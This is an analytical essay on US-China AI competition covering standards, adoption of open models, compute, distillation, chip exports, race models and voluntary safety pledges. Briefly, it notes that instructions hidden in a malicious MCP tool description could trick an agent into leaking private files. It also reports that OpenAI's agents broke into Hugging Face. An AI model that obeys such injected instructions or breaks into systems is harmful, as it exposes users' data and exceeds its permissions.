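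Europe set the dominant standard for digital mobile phones before it led the industry. In 1987 operators from 13 European countries agreed to build a single system, GSM, and a European directive reserved radio frequencies for it. The United States let each operator choose a technology and ended up with several incompatible ones. By the late 2000s roughly four in five of the world's mobile connections used GSM or its successors. In 1998 Nokia of Finland overtook Motorola of Illinois as the largest maker of mobile phones. In this case the standard helped to create the leading industry, the reverse of what the White House expects.

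In 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, Chinese companies gained influence by sending large numbers of engineers and proposals to 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications. In 2016 the partnership chose polar codes for the network's control signals. Huawei had championed this error-correcting method, which a Turkish professor, Erdal Arıkan, invented. For most of the data, 3GPP chose a different method, which Qualcomm and others preferred. The US government later kept Huawei's equipment out of American networks, but 5G phones in America still use polar codes. In 2019 the government also put Huawei on an export blacklist. This was meant to weaken Huawei, but it also weakened the American side in standards meetings, where some American companies stopped speaking freely because they weren't sure the law allowed them to share technology with Huawei's engineers. The Commerce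 Department didn't fix this until June 2020.

In 2012, the law professor Anu Bradford described another route to influence, which she called the "Brussels effect". Companies that want to sell in the European Union have to obey its rules, and often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of a product. The EU required new phones to have a USB-C charging port from the end of 2024. Apple, which had used its own connector for a decade, switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023. The EU's influence came from its law and its market of 450 million people. No European company was a leading phone maker by then, and an industry group led largely by American companies had designed USB-C.

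The effect disappears when maintaining a separate European version costs less than following the European rule everywhere. If following the rule in the rest of the world costs a company $40 million a year and a separate European product costs $60 million, the company will sell the European version everywhere. If the separate product costs $10 million, the company will sell the European version only in Europe. When another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores on iPhones, Apple allowed them in Europe and kept its old rules in most other countries.

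### Which models people use

America has the most capable models and most of the money, but no single count covers all the ways people use AI. RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* tracked visits to the websites of American and Chinese chatbots. According to Conversable Economist (2026), the data came from 135 countries and left out anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted downloads of about 1,500 open language models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, gives newer totals from the same site in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

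OpenRouter is a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. It measures use in tokens, the fragments of words that models process. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reported OpenRouter's figures for a week in October. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for language models that researchers had used in their work, not just mentioned or used to polish the text.

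| Measure | American models | Chinese models | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to chatbot sites, August 2025 (RAND) | About 93% | At most 7% | Downloaded models, and anything since |
| Downloads of open models up to March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 723 million | 1.15 billion | Closed models |
| Hugging Face downloads in 2026, up to August (CCPIT) | Google 418 million, Meta 227 million | Alibaba's Qwen 2.045 billion | Closed models and other download sites |
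| Tokens on OpenRouter, 5–11 October 2026 (Chu) | 18.97 trillion | 86.74 trillion | Customers who buy directly from a developer |
| Scientific papers that used one family of models, 2026 (Dunivin) | OpenAI's GPT 44.2% | Qwen 22.0% | Papers that compare several families |

America led among people who use chatbots in a browser, at least in 2025, while China leads among developers choosing a model to build on. A national accelerationist has to decide which group to count before judging which ecosystem is largest.

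Some of the Chinese figures are less impressive than they look. A download is any request for a model's files, including automatic requests from testing software. About three quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report* were of small models, and in February 2026 six small Qwen models had as many downloads as six other developers combined. Among large models, OpenAI's and Nvidia's open releases did exceptionally well for their size. Alibaba advertises more than 3 billion downloads, which *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compares with Google's and Meta's totals from Hugging Face alone. Alibaba's Hugging Face total is 2.045 billion, still about three times Google's and Meta's combined. On OpenRouter, the two national totals cover only 61% of the week's tokens.

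Models also have an advantage in their home country. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of single-family papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Hugging Face (2026) also found, more generally, that developers often choose models that suit their own language.

Leads in these markets don't last, contrary to what Arthur's model would predict. Lambert and Brand describe three periods since 2023, in which the French company Mistral, then Meta's Llama, then Qwen and DeepSeek dominated open models. The share of new adaptations based on Llama fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% by February 2026, while the share based on Qwen rose from 1% to 69% in about two years. In science, GPT's share of single-family papers fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%. Hugging Face estimates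 that active interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Switching is easy, including for OpenAI's own customers, because many developers, DeepSeek among them, accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, which has become a de facto standard.

Qwen's lead may last longer, though Mistral and Meta also looked well placed in early 2024. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August report, which counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with roughly 200 more every day. Each adaptation for a new language or task makes Qwen more attractive to the next user. Luong (2026) describes this feedback in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, and adds that low prices drive it.

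America's strongest de facto standard is CUDA, Nvidia's chip software. It too could weaken, because Chinese developers now release open models with explicit support for Chinese chips, according to Hugging Face.

### Whether people choose the best tool

Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen's firm a16z, argued in April 2025 that people everywhere will choose American AI tools as long as they are the best available. Semafor's *The US ‘must win’ the AI race with China* (2025) reports his example that a billion people in India use WhatsApp because it was invented in Silicon Valley. Estimates of the app's users in India are usually closer to half a billion.

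WhatsApp is a poor example of quality winning, since its success in India comes from a network effect. Indians use it because their relatives do, and a slightly better messenger would be no use to someone whose relatives weren't on it. This effect is much weaker for AI models, as a farmer's chatbot works just as well if the neighbours use a different one. If Midha is right that quality decides, America's lead lasts only as long as its models stay ahead, and if he is wrong, building the best model isn't enough to keep that lead.

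His firm's own data suggest that it isn't enough. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* summarises a study by a16z and OpenRouter, in which Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of use in late 2024 to nearly 30% within a few months of 2025. Those figures cover use on OpenRouter, although the headline presents them as global. The most capable models in that period were American. The start-up Lindy AI cut its costs by 90% when it moved from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, and Airbnb's chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap". These are American companies, so foreign loyalties don't explain the choice. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, America could regain the lead in open-model capability in 2026 and developers could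 still use its models far less than Chinese ones.

Midha could reply that people use cheap models for routine work and pay more for American ones when the work is difficult. Lindy's saving implies a tenfold difference in price. If that held for everything on OpenRouter, the American models would have earned about twice as much as the Chinese ones in the October week, despite processing less than a quarter as many tokens. That would help American companies' profits, but a de facto standard depends more on how many people build on a technology than on how much they pay for it.

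The condition "so long as they're the best available" also requires continued access. When Washington blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, Indian technology executives told companies to treat it as a warning about relying on foreign AI, although Indian users were not yet directly affected (*Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access*, 2026). Midha had predicted this reaction in the same interview, saying that every country would want to run its own infrastructure "so they control their AI". Open-weight models are the obvious way to do this, and most of the popular ones are currently Chinese. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) therefore calls for Washington to support American open models and encourage more permissive licences.

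### Protocols for AI agents

AI agents are the best evidence for the White House's claim. To be useful, an agent has to connect to calendars, databases and other programs. Without a common method, developers would have to build 10,000 connections to make ten models work with a thousand tools. A common method reduces the work to 1,010 implementations, because each model and each tool has to support it only once.

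Anthropic published such a method, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. OpenAI and Google announced support within about five months, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also adopted it, though no government or committee had approved it. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents pass work to each other. A protocol is more like WhatsApp than a chatbot because it has value only if others use it. Once companies had built thousands of connections to MCP, a Chinese alternative would have had to be much better to replace it, as Arthur's model predicts.

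But Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI when it released MCP, so it mattered more that MCP was early and useful, and that most of the other leading developers were nearby. Anthropic also had to give up control, because competitors don't like to depend on a specification that one of them can change. In December 2025 it handed MCP to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Google had already given Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation. The leading country's companies chose the standards, but they now have to persuade others before changing them.

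Developers also adopted MCP before it was secure, because it saved them work. The first version had no standard way for a remote tool to check who was connecting to it, and Anthropic added one four months later. Researchers then showed that instructions hidden in a malicious tool's description could trick an agent into leaking private files.

### Who writes the ISO standards

The United States formally leads SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. ISO lists ANSI, its American member, as the committee's secretariat, and an American, Wael Diab, as chair until the end of 2027. These positions carry less power than they seem to, because the secretariat organises documents and ballots, and ISO's rules require a chair to set aside national positions.

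An early list of the committee's membership, in a presentation hosted by ITU, had 22 participating members. If only those 22 voted on a final draft, six votes against would block it under ISO's rules, so a country opposed to the draft would need five others to join it. By December 2022, the committee had 52 national bodies, including observers, according to ANSI (2022).

Votes rarely decide much. The *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) passed unanimously unless the record noted otherwise. The people who write the drafts have more influence, and they come from many countries. The leaders of the five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). In October 2020 the committee reappointed editors for eleven projects. Four projects had British editors, two had German, two had French, and one each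 had Indian, Japanese and Chinese editors, while none had an American. Ireland's AI industry is far smaller than California's, but Ireland leads the group on trustworthiness because someone there was willing to do the job for years.

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI inside an organisation, came out of this system. The committee set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a plan a year later and published the standard in December 2023. During that time OpenAI released GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Auditors have since certified Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business against the standard, so leading American AI companies follow rules that they only partly wrote. However, the standard sets no limits on what a model can do, and a company can meet it without changing its model.

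Leadership in building AI helps in a standards committee because a leading company's engineers can speak from experience. Huawei's success in 5G shows how much they can achieve. But a country has to take part and accept the choice of committee, and other governments may prefer one where they have more votes. A report by the China-based World Internet Conference, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), proposed a framework centred on the United Nations.

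### Europe's rules and its missing standards

The EU's AI Act is the largest test of whether a region can set safety standards without leading the industry. It applies to anyone who sells AI in Europe, including American and Chinese companies. For high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices, it relies on technical standards to turn broad legal duties into requirements engineers can check.

Those standards are late. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, reached public comment only in October 2025. The European committee, JTC 21, has a cooperation agreement with ISO's SC 42, but it had to write much of the material itself rather than adopt ISO's work. ISO's 42001 mainly helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the AI Act protects the health, safety and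 rights of other people. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, by up to 16 months, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

Accelerationists have a point about Europe's delay. European standards can't spread before they exist, and American and Chinese companies have had several extra years to establish their own practices. Still, no one else's standard has filled the gap in European law. A company that sells hiring software in Germany will have to meet Europe's requirements when they take effect, however popular its product has become by then.

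For the most capable general-purpose models, Europe has moved faster. Independent experts appointed by the Commission finished a code of practice in July 2025, and following it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. The safety section sets out how developers should assess and reduce severe risks such as loss of control, and the drafters took a good deal of it from policies that the leading developers had already published. American companies therefore influenced a European safety standard because they had experience the drafters lacked, but the drafters decided what to keep, and the Commission can enforce the AI Act.

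How far these rules spread will depend on how much it costs to make a separate version for Europe. Developers can easily filter a chatbot's answers differently in each country, so rules about what users see will mostly stay in Europe. Rules about testing a model before release are more likely to spread, because a developer does the tests once and the results are equally useful elsewhere. A developer could also leave Europe out, so Europe can insist on its own terms only while developers want European customers more than they dislike the rules. Meta's licence for some of its Llama models, for example, did not allow companies based in the EU to use the versions that can read images.

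A safety standard for an American product can start in another country where people use it, as happened with WhatsApp in India. In 2018, after false rumours on the app had led to mob killings there, the Indian government pressed WhatsApp to act. WhatsApp limited users in India to forwarding a message to five chats at a time, and in January 2019 it extended the limit worldwide.

China is the clearest exception to American leadership in safety rules. Companies there must register public chatbots with the authorities before launch, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer theirs in the country.

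### Whose values travel with a model

Midha also said that cultural norms shape AI and that AI shapes them in turn, and there is some evidence for the first claim. In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model questions from international opinion surveys and compared its answers with those of people in each country. By default, the model's answers were closest to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked it to answer as someone from another country would, its answers moved towards that country's, though they sometimes reflected stereotypes. Developers therefore influence a model's default answers, even if they don't intend to.

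Chinese developers have less choice, since Chinese law requires public chatbots to uphold official values. This hasn't put many customers off, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. Most have no reason to care. A company in Nairobi that uses Qwen to sort invoices won't ask it about the Tiananmen Square massacre. But the censorship is a problem for a publisher that builds a history tutor on Qwen, and the publisher may not notice it until a pupil asks about the massacre.

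The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025 to answer questions the original had avoided, and released the new version. But retraining takes effort and knowledge of what to look for, so most of the 151,448 models derived from Qwen probably keep any political tendencies their developers didn't test for. Users of closed chatbots can't retrain them, so a company like OpenAI has more lasting influence over the defaults its customers get than Alibaba has over the defaults of people who download Qwen. OpenAI can also change those defaults for all its customers overnight, including in response to the US government.

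## Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

Politicians in Washington usually answer calls for slower AI development by saying that China would carry on regardless and America would lose its lead. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Donald Trump made a version of this argument on 13 September 2026, when a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. The same day, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress wouldn't lead on AI safety rules and called losing the edge over China a "national security threat", according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

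TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* quotes the vice president's description of the companies that month. In February, Vance had told the radio host Glenn Beck that America was ahead in the race and that dominance in AI was critical for military defence. Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'* takes its title from that interview.

The full argument is that China is close behind, that its companies wouldn't slow down if American ones did, that better AI would give the Chinese government military and economic power over other countries, and that it would use that power worse than America would. Recursive self-improvement makes even a short delay look serious. Suppose that AI doubles the speed of research once it reaches a certain level, and that China reaches that level three months after America. In those three months American researchers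 do six months' work, so their lead grows from three months' work to six. If China got there first, its lead would grow in the same way.

Accelerationists can also argue that a leading Chinese developer might be less careful than an American one. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026. It found that the model's safeguards let it help build cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those on American models. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, an American company.

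Dario Amodei accepts much of this argument. According to Chen, he wants democratic countries to slow down only as much as they can without losing America's lead. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, calls the argument a "self-serving con". His *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026) says that accelerationists turned to the China argument because telling voters that delay is murder was "a political loser", and that many of them have money in AI. Hyams is on the board of a super PAC that campaigns for AI rules. He also claims that China isn't close to catching up, that it would probably slow down if America did, and that the administration's chip sales show that it doesn't believe its own warnings.

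### How many months ahead

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

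When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. It grew by a day every day after that, but this didn't mean that Chinese developers had become worse at building AI. The figure is based on when an American company reached 337 points, and doesn't measure how long Moonshot will need to reach the 368 points that Claude Fable 5.2 had by December. It also covers only models that the public can use. Companies in both countries may have better ones in-house, and a Chinese developer that keeps its best model closed isn't counted.

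Other measurements give larger gaps. Using a different general index, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Barry estimates a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In October the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between closed models from March and April, while the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

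China may not be further behind in cybersecurity than in AI overall. CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched an American model from four months earlier on cybersecurity and one from six months earlier overall. Britain's AI Security Institute put the same model four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests that anyone can download and eight to ten months on private ones. Together, these estimates suggest that China's best public models are three to ten months behind, and that the low end understates the gap.

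In some fields China may not be behind. According to a Brookings podcast on the two countries' strategies, America leads in software and AI agents, while China leads in physical AI such as robots. A model that is half a year behind can also still do harm. In a controlled test reported by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 used published fixes to work out how to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

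### How much computing power

Hyams uses chips rather than benchmarks to support his claim that China isn't close. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more.

That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling through 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but the true number could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. The world has the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, based on Google owning about 5 million, or a quarter of the total. Adding the smuggled chips raises China's share to roughly 8%, or 13% at the high end. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* counts chips by where they end up, whoever owns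 them, and finds that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in America and about 10% is in China.

America therefore has about seven times China's capacity. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so it takes a little over two years to grow sevenfold. If models' ability depended on chips alone, China's would be about two years behind. They are much closer, so the 5% figure is weak support for Hyams's claim that China isn't close to catching up. Chinese developers must be using their chips more efficiently, devoting more of them to training, or getting help from American models.

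But computing power will matter more if AI takes over AI research, because it limits how many AI systems a country can have doing research at once. With seven times as many chips, America could run about seven times as many of these systems as China. In this scenario, which accelerationists fear most, America may therefore have more time to spare than the benchmark gap suggests. China could narrow the difference by pooling its chips in one project, though Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has 7% of the capacity of the biggest American one.

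### Learning from the leader

The help from American models is called distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, keeps the good answers, and adjusts the student until it tends to answer in the same way. In the original method, the student also learns from the probability that the teacher gives each possible next word, by making this quantity as small as possible:

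loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)

The sum runs over all possible words and is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Outsiders can usually see only a closed model's text, so they train on that. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens, would cost $50,000, a tiny fraction of what the teacher's developer spent learning to produce them.

If Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, they will slow down when American developers do. If America were four months ahead and halved its pace for a year, it would make six months' progress instead of twelve.

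| Share of China's progress that depends on American models | China's progress in the year | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | China leads by 2 months |
| One third | 10 months | None |
| Half | 9 months | 1 month |
| All | 6 months | 4 months |

Nobody knows how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distilling American models. American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese developers of doing this, and when no major Chinese model appeared for two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences, some took the gap as evidence that the accusations were true. 佘 (2026) replies in the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot improved Kimi despite those defences. Moonshot attributes the previous version's gains to its own inventions in the model's architecture and training.

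A chatbot's answers don't reveal its architecture, so some of Moonshot's work must be original. But a company can design its own architecture and still train it on the answers of another company's model. Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't show that Moonshot can do without American models, because it only matched one that was already two months old. Training on another model's answers is also a much better way to catch up with that model than to overtake it. If America slowed down for long enough, Chinese developers might catch up and then have to make further progress on their own, with a seventh of the computing power.

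The type of slowdown matters too, because Chinese companies can distil only the models they can use. If American companies released models later but kept developing them at full speed, Chinese companies would have to wait to distil them, and the American companies would not give up any of their lead. But this would do little about the dangers of models used internally. Pausing development while continuing to sell the latest model would do more about those dangers, but it would let Chinese companies keep distilling that model and narrow the gap.

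### Selling chips to China

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. The newest American chips remained off limits. Hyams objects that if the administration were truly worried about China, "they would not be arming China".

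Trump said the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had defended H20 sales on strategic grounds, saying that America should sell Chinese developers enough to get them addicted to its technology. David Sacks argued that a ban would leave the Chinese market to Huawei, which could use the revenue to improve its chips and compete abroad. The rules for H200 licences require evidence that exports won't reduce supply to American buyers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

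The argument about Huawei has some support. After Washington tightened the rules on the H20, Nvidia paused its official exports, and Huawei became the largest source of AI computing power in China. But Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips, so Huawei couldn't come close to replacing what Nvidia would sell. A million H200s would nearly double the roughly one million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025.

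Selling Nvidia's chips to China is defensible if the goal is to keep CUDA the world's de facto standard, because Chinese developers who use the chips also use Nvidia's software. The sales are harder to defend for anyone who says that America can't spare a few weeks for safety testing, since a Chinese model trained on American chips is just as much of a rival. Many supporters of the race with China also object to the sales, and in January 2026 the Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress block them. The charge of inconsistency is therefore fair against the administration, but it doesn't apply to accelerationists who oppose the sales.

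### What China already restrains

China regulates its AI developers. The government has regulated recommendation algorithms since 2022, deepfakes since January 2023 and public chatbots since August 2023, and it has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Hyams also cites rules to protect children and a court ruling that a company can't dismiss workers in order to replace them with AI.

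Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies also warned of larger dangers in a September 2025 safety framework, including people losing control of advanced AI and using it to make weapons. Hyams reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, argued that AI threatens Communist Party rule and called for more control.

These controls are evidence that Beijing will burden its AI industry for the sake of political order, but weaker evidence that it would slow the development of its most capable models. Most of the rules concern the content that AI systems show the public, and a developer can comply with all of them while training as fast as its chips allow. The government also wants AI adopted quickly. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027.

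The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls the idea that China wouldn't slow down if America did "complete BS" in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations. The experts in Chen's article are less encouraging. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, says America will not constrain China's progress. Xin Qiang of Fudan University wants common rules, but not ones that "lock in existing technological advantages". That is a problem for Amodei, because a slowdown designed to preserve America's lead would lock in its advantage. America could adopt such a policy alone, but China would probably not agree to it.

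### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this situation in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

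Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The rival can still win by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It cuts corners when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s

and that is true when s is above Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, and the risk of disaster is whatever remains.

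To put this in months, suppose that making AI fully safe would take a year of extra work. The risk of disaster would then be:

| American lead | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages depend on an invented figure for how much safety work slows the leader, so they aren't forecasts, but they help explain the dispute. A longer lead makes the race safer, which supports tighter chip controls and counts against selling H200s. But it does so only because the leader uses the lead for safety work, whereas Trump wants to keep all of it.

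Halving the enmity, e, reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead, and may be easier. Anyone who takes "We win, they lose" literally sets e close to 1, and in the model that belief itself raises the risk. Sebastian Mallaby would set e much lower. In an interview published by CFR, he suggests that a somewhat stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilising, because the only country ever to drop atomic bombs did so while it had a monopoly. The comparison with nuclear weapons holds only as long as governments control their AI as firmly as they control their bombs.

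More teams make the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 4, and enmity is 1, the average risk is 23% with two teams and 45% with five. America alone has at least three leading developers, so beating China wouldn't end the race. Knowing who is ahead also adds to the danger. With two teams, the risk falls from 23% to zero if neither knows its own or its rival's capability, since a team that doesn't know it is narrowly behind has less reason to take risks.

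Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed a single race that somebody wins outright. If the two countries instead face the same choice month after month, each can punish the other for cheating. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, works out when this threat can sustain cooperation, which depends on how patient the countries are and how soon they notice cheating. Suppose each country gets 10 points a month while both go slowly and 4 while both race, and a secret racer gets 12 until the other finds out and races for good. If each month counts for 90% as much as the one before, a country gains by cheating only if it stays hidden for more than 13 months. But if a secret racer could win outright within a year, the punishment would come too late. Dasdan judges the conditions for an AI agreement worse than those for past arms control on most counts.

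Hyams finds encouragement in arms control. He writes that after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, America led a global collaboration instead of urging private companies to build reactors and weapons as fast as possible. He leaves out that America also raced to build weapons. Its arsenal grew from fewer than 200 nuclear warheads in 1949 to more than 30,000 by the mid-1960s, before the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968. The two countries did cooperate while they were enemies, but only after years in which a mistake could have killed millions.

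### What it achieves to slow down alone

Anthropic's delay in training its next model is a small test of slowing down alone. Amodei revealed the delay on 30 November 2026, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). It will last at least six weeks, until January, and the company's other research continues.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, added Anthropic's delay of a training run to its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later in the model. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small largely because Anthropic continued the research that makes later runs better.

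Three days is about a thirtieth of the gap that Raschka measured, so Anthropic has not handed the lead to China. It hasn't gained much time for safety either. Its next model will be at least six weeks late, and its American competitors can use those weeks to win its customers. A company that slows down alone bears most of the disadvantage itself, which is why Amodei wants a law that applies to its competitors too.

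Such a law would slow development more. Lifland estimates that if Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive three and a half to five months later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. A single wait delays progress by less than its own length, but the delays add up as one model follows another.

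A delay of three and a half to five months would use up most or all of America's lead on the general benchmarks if China carried on at full speed. If a third or more of China's progress depends on American models, the lead would last longer. So the accelerationist premise that slowing down would hand China the lead is false for a delay like Anthropic's, uncertain for a waiting period of three and a half to five months, and probably true for a slowdown of several years by America alone.

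Lifland thinks safety requires several years, and he agrees with accelerationists that America isn't far enough ahead to take that long by itself. He would have America pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume research, as slowly as it could without losing. The plan risks some of America's lead for a chance at an agreement, and America would lose more of that lead the longer the talks lasted.

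## Whether developers can be left to set their own safety standards

Lifland's plan depends on the American government, but David Sacks thinks a developer that fears what it is building can simply stop. Many accelerationists likewise believe customers and lawsuits will make developers set adequate safety standards.

The argument Sacks made in September 2026 is strongest in this form. Developers know their systems better than any official does, and they see how a model behaves months before outsiders can use it. If the model does damage, they lose customers and face product liability claims. They also control the machines, so they can stop a model within minutes, whereas an agency has to write a rule and defend it in court. A good safety record should also be worth money, since 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to a Reuters/Ipsos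 poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Sacks also thought people were inflating the danger for political reasons. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" the Anthropic researcher's resignation that set off the September debate. Whether he is right has little bearing on how well developers control their models.

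The weak point is the claim that developers bear the losses. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts considered AI developers and governance bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks, but users and the general public most exposed to them. They estimated a 16.6% chance that, if everyone carried on as usual, competition between developers or states would lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical precautions, the estimate fell to between 5% and 10%. These are opinions, not measured frequencies, but they suggest that precautions would help and that developers have too little reason of their own to take them.

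### What the companies signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch but did not sign.

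The companies promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models through "robust internal controls", and to give a team enough authority to keep the models from hacking into other systems. Each company would hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls worked, and a committee of its board would review the internal and external reports. The signatories added that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". The Associated Press reported that the companies were already doing some of this, or had promised it before.

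The accord had no deadlines at first. A White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed the dates set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

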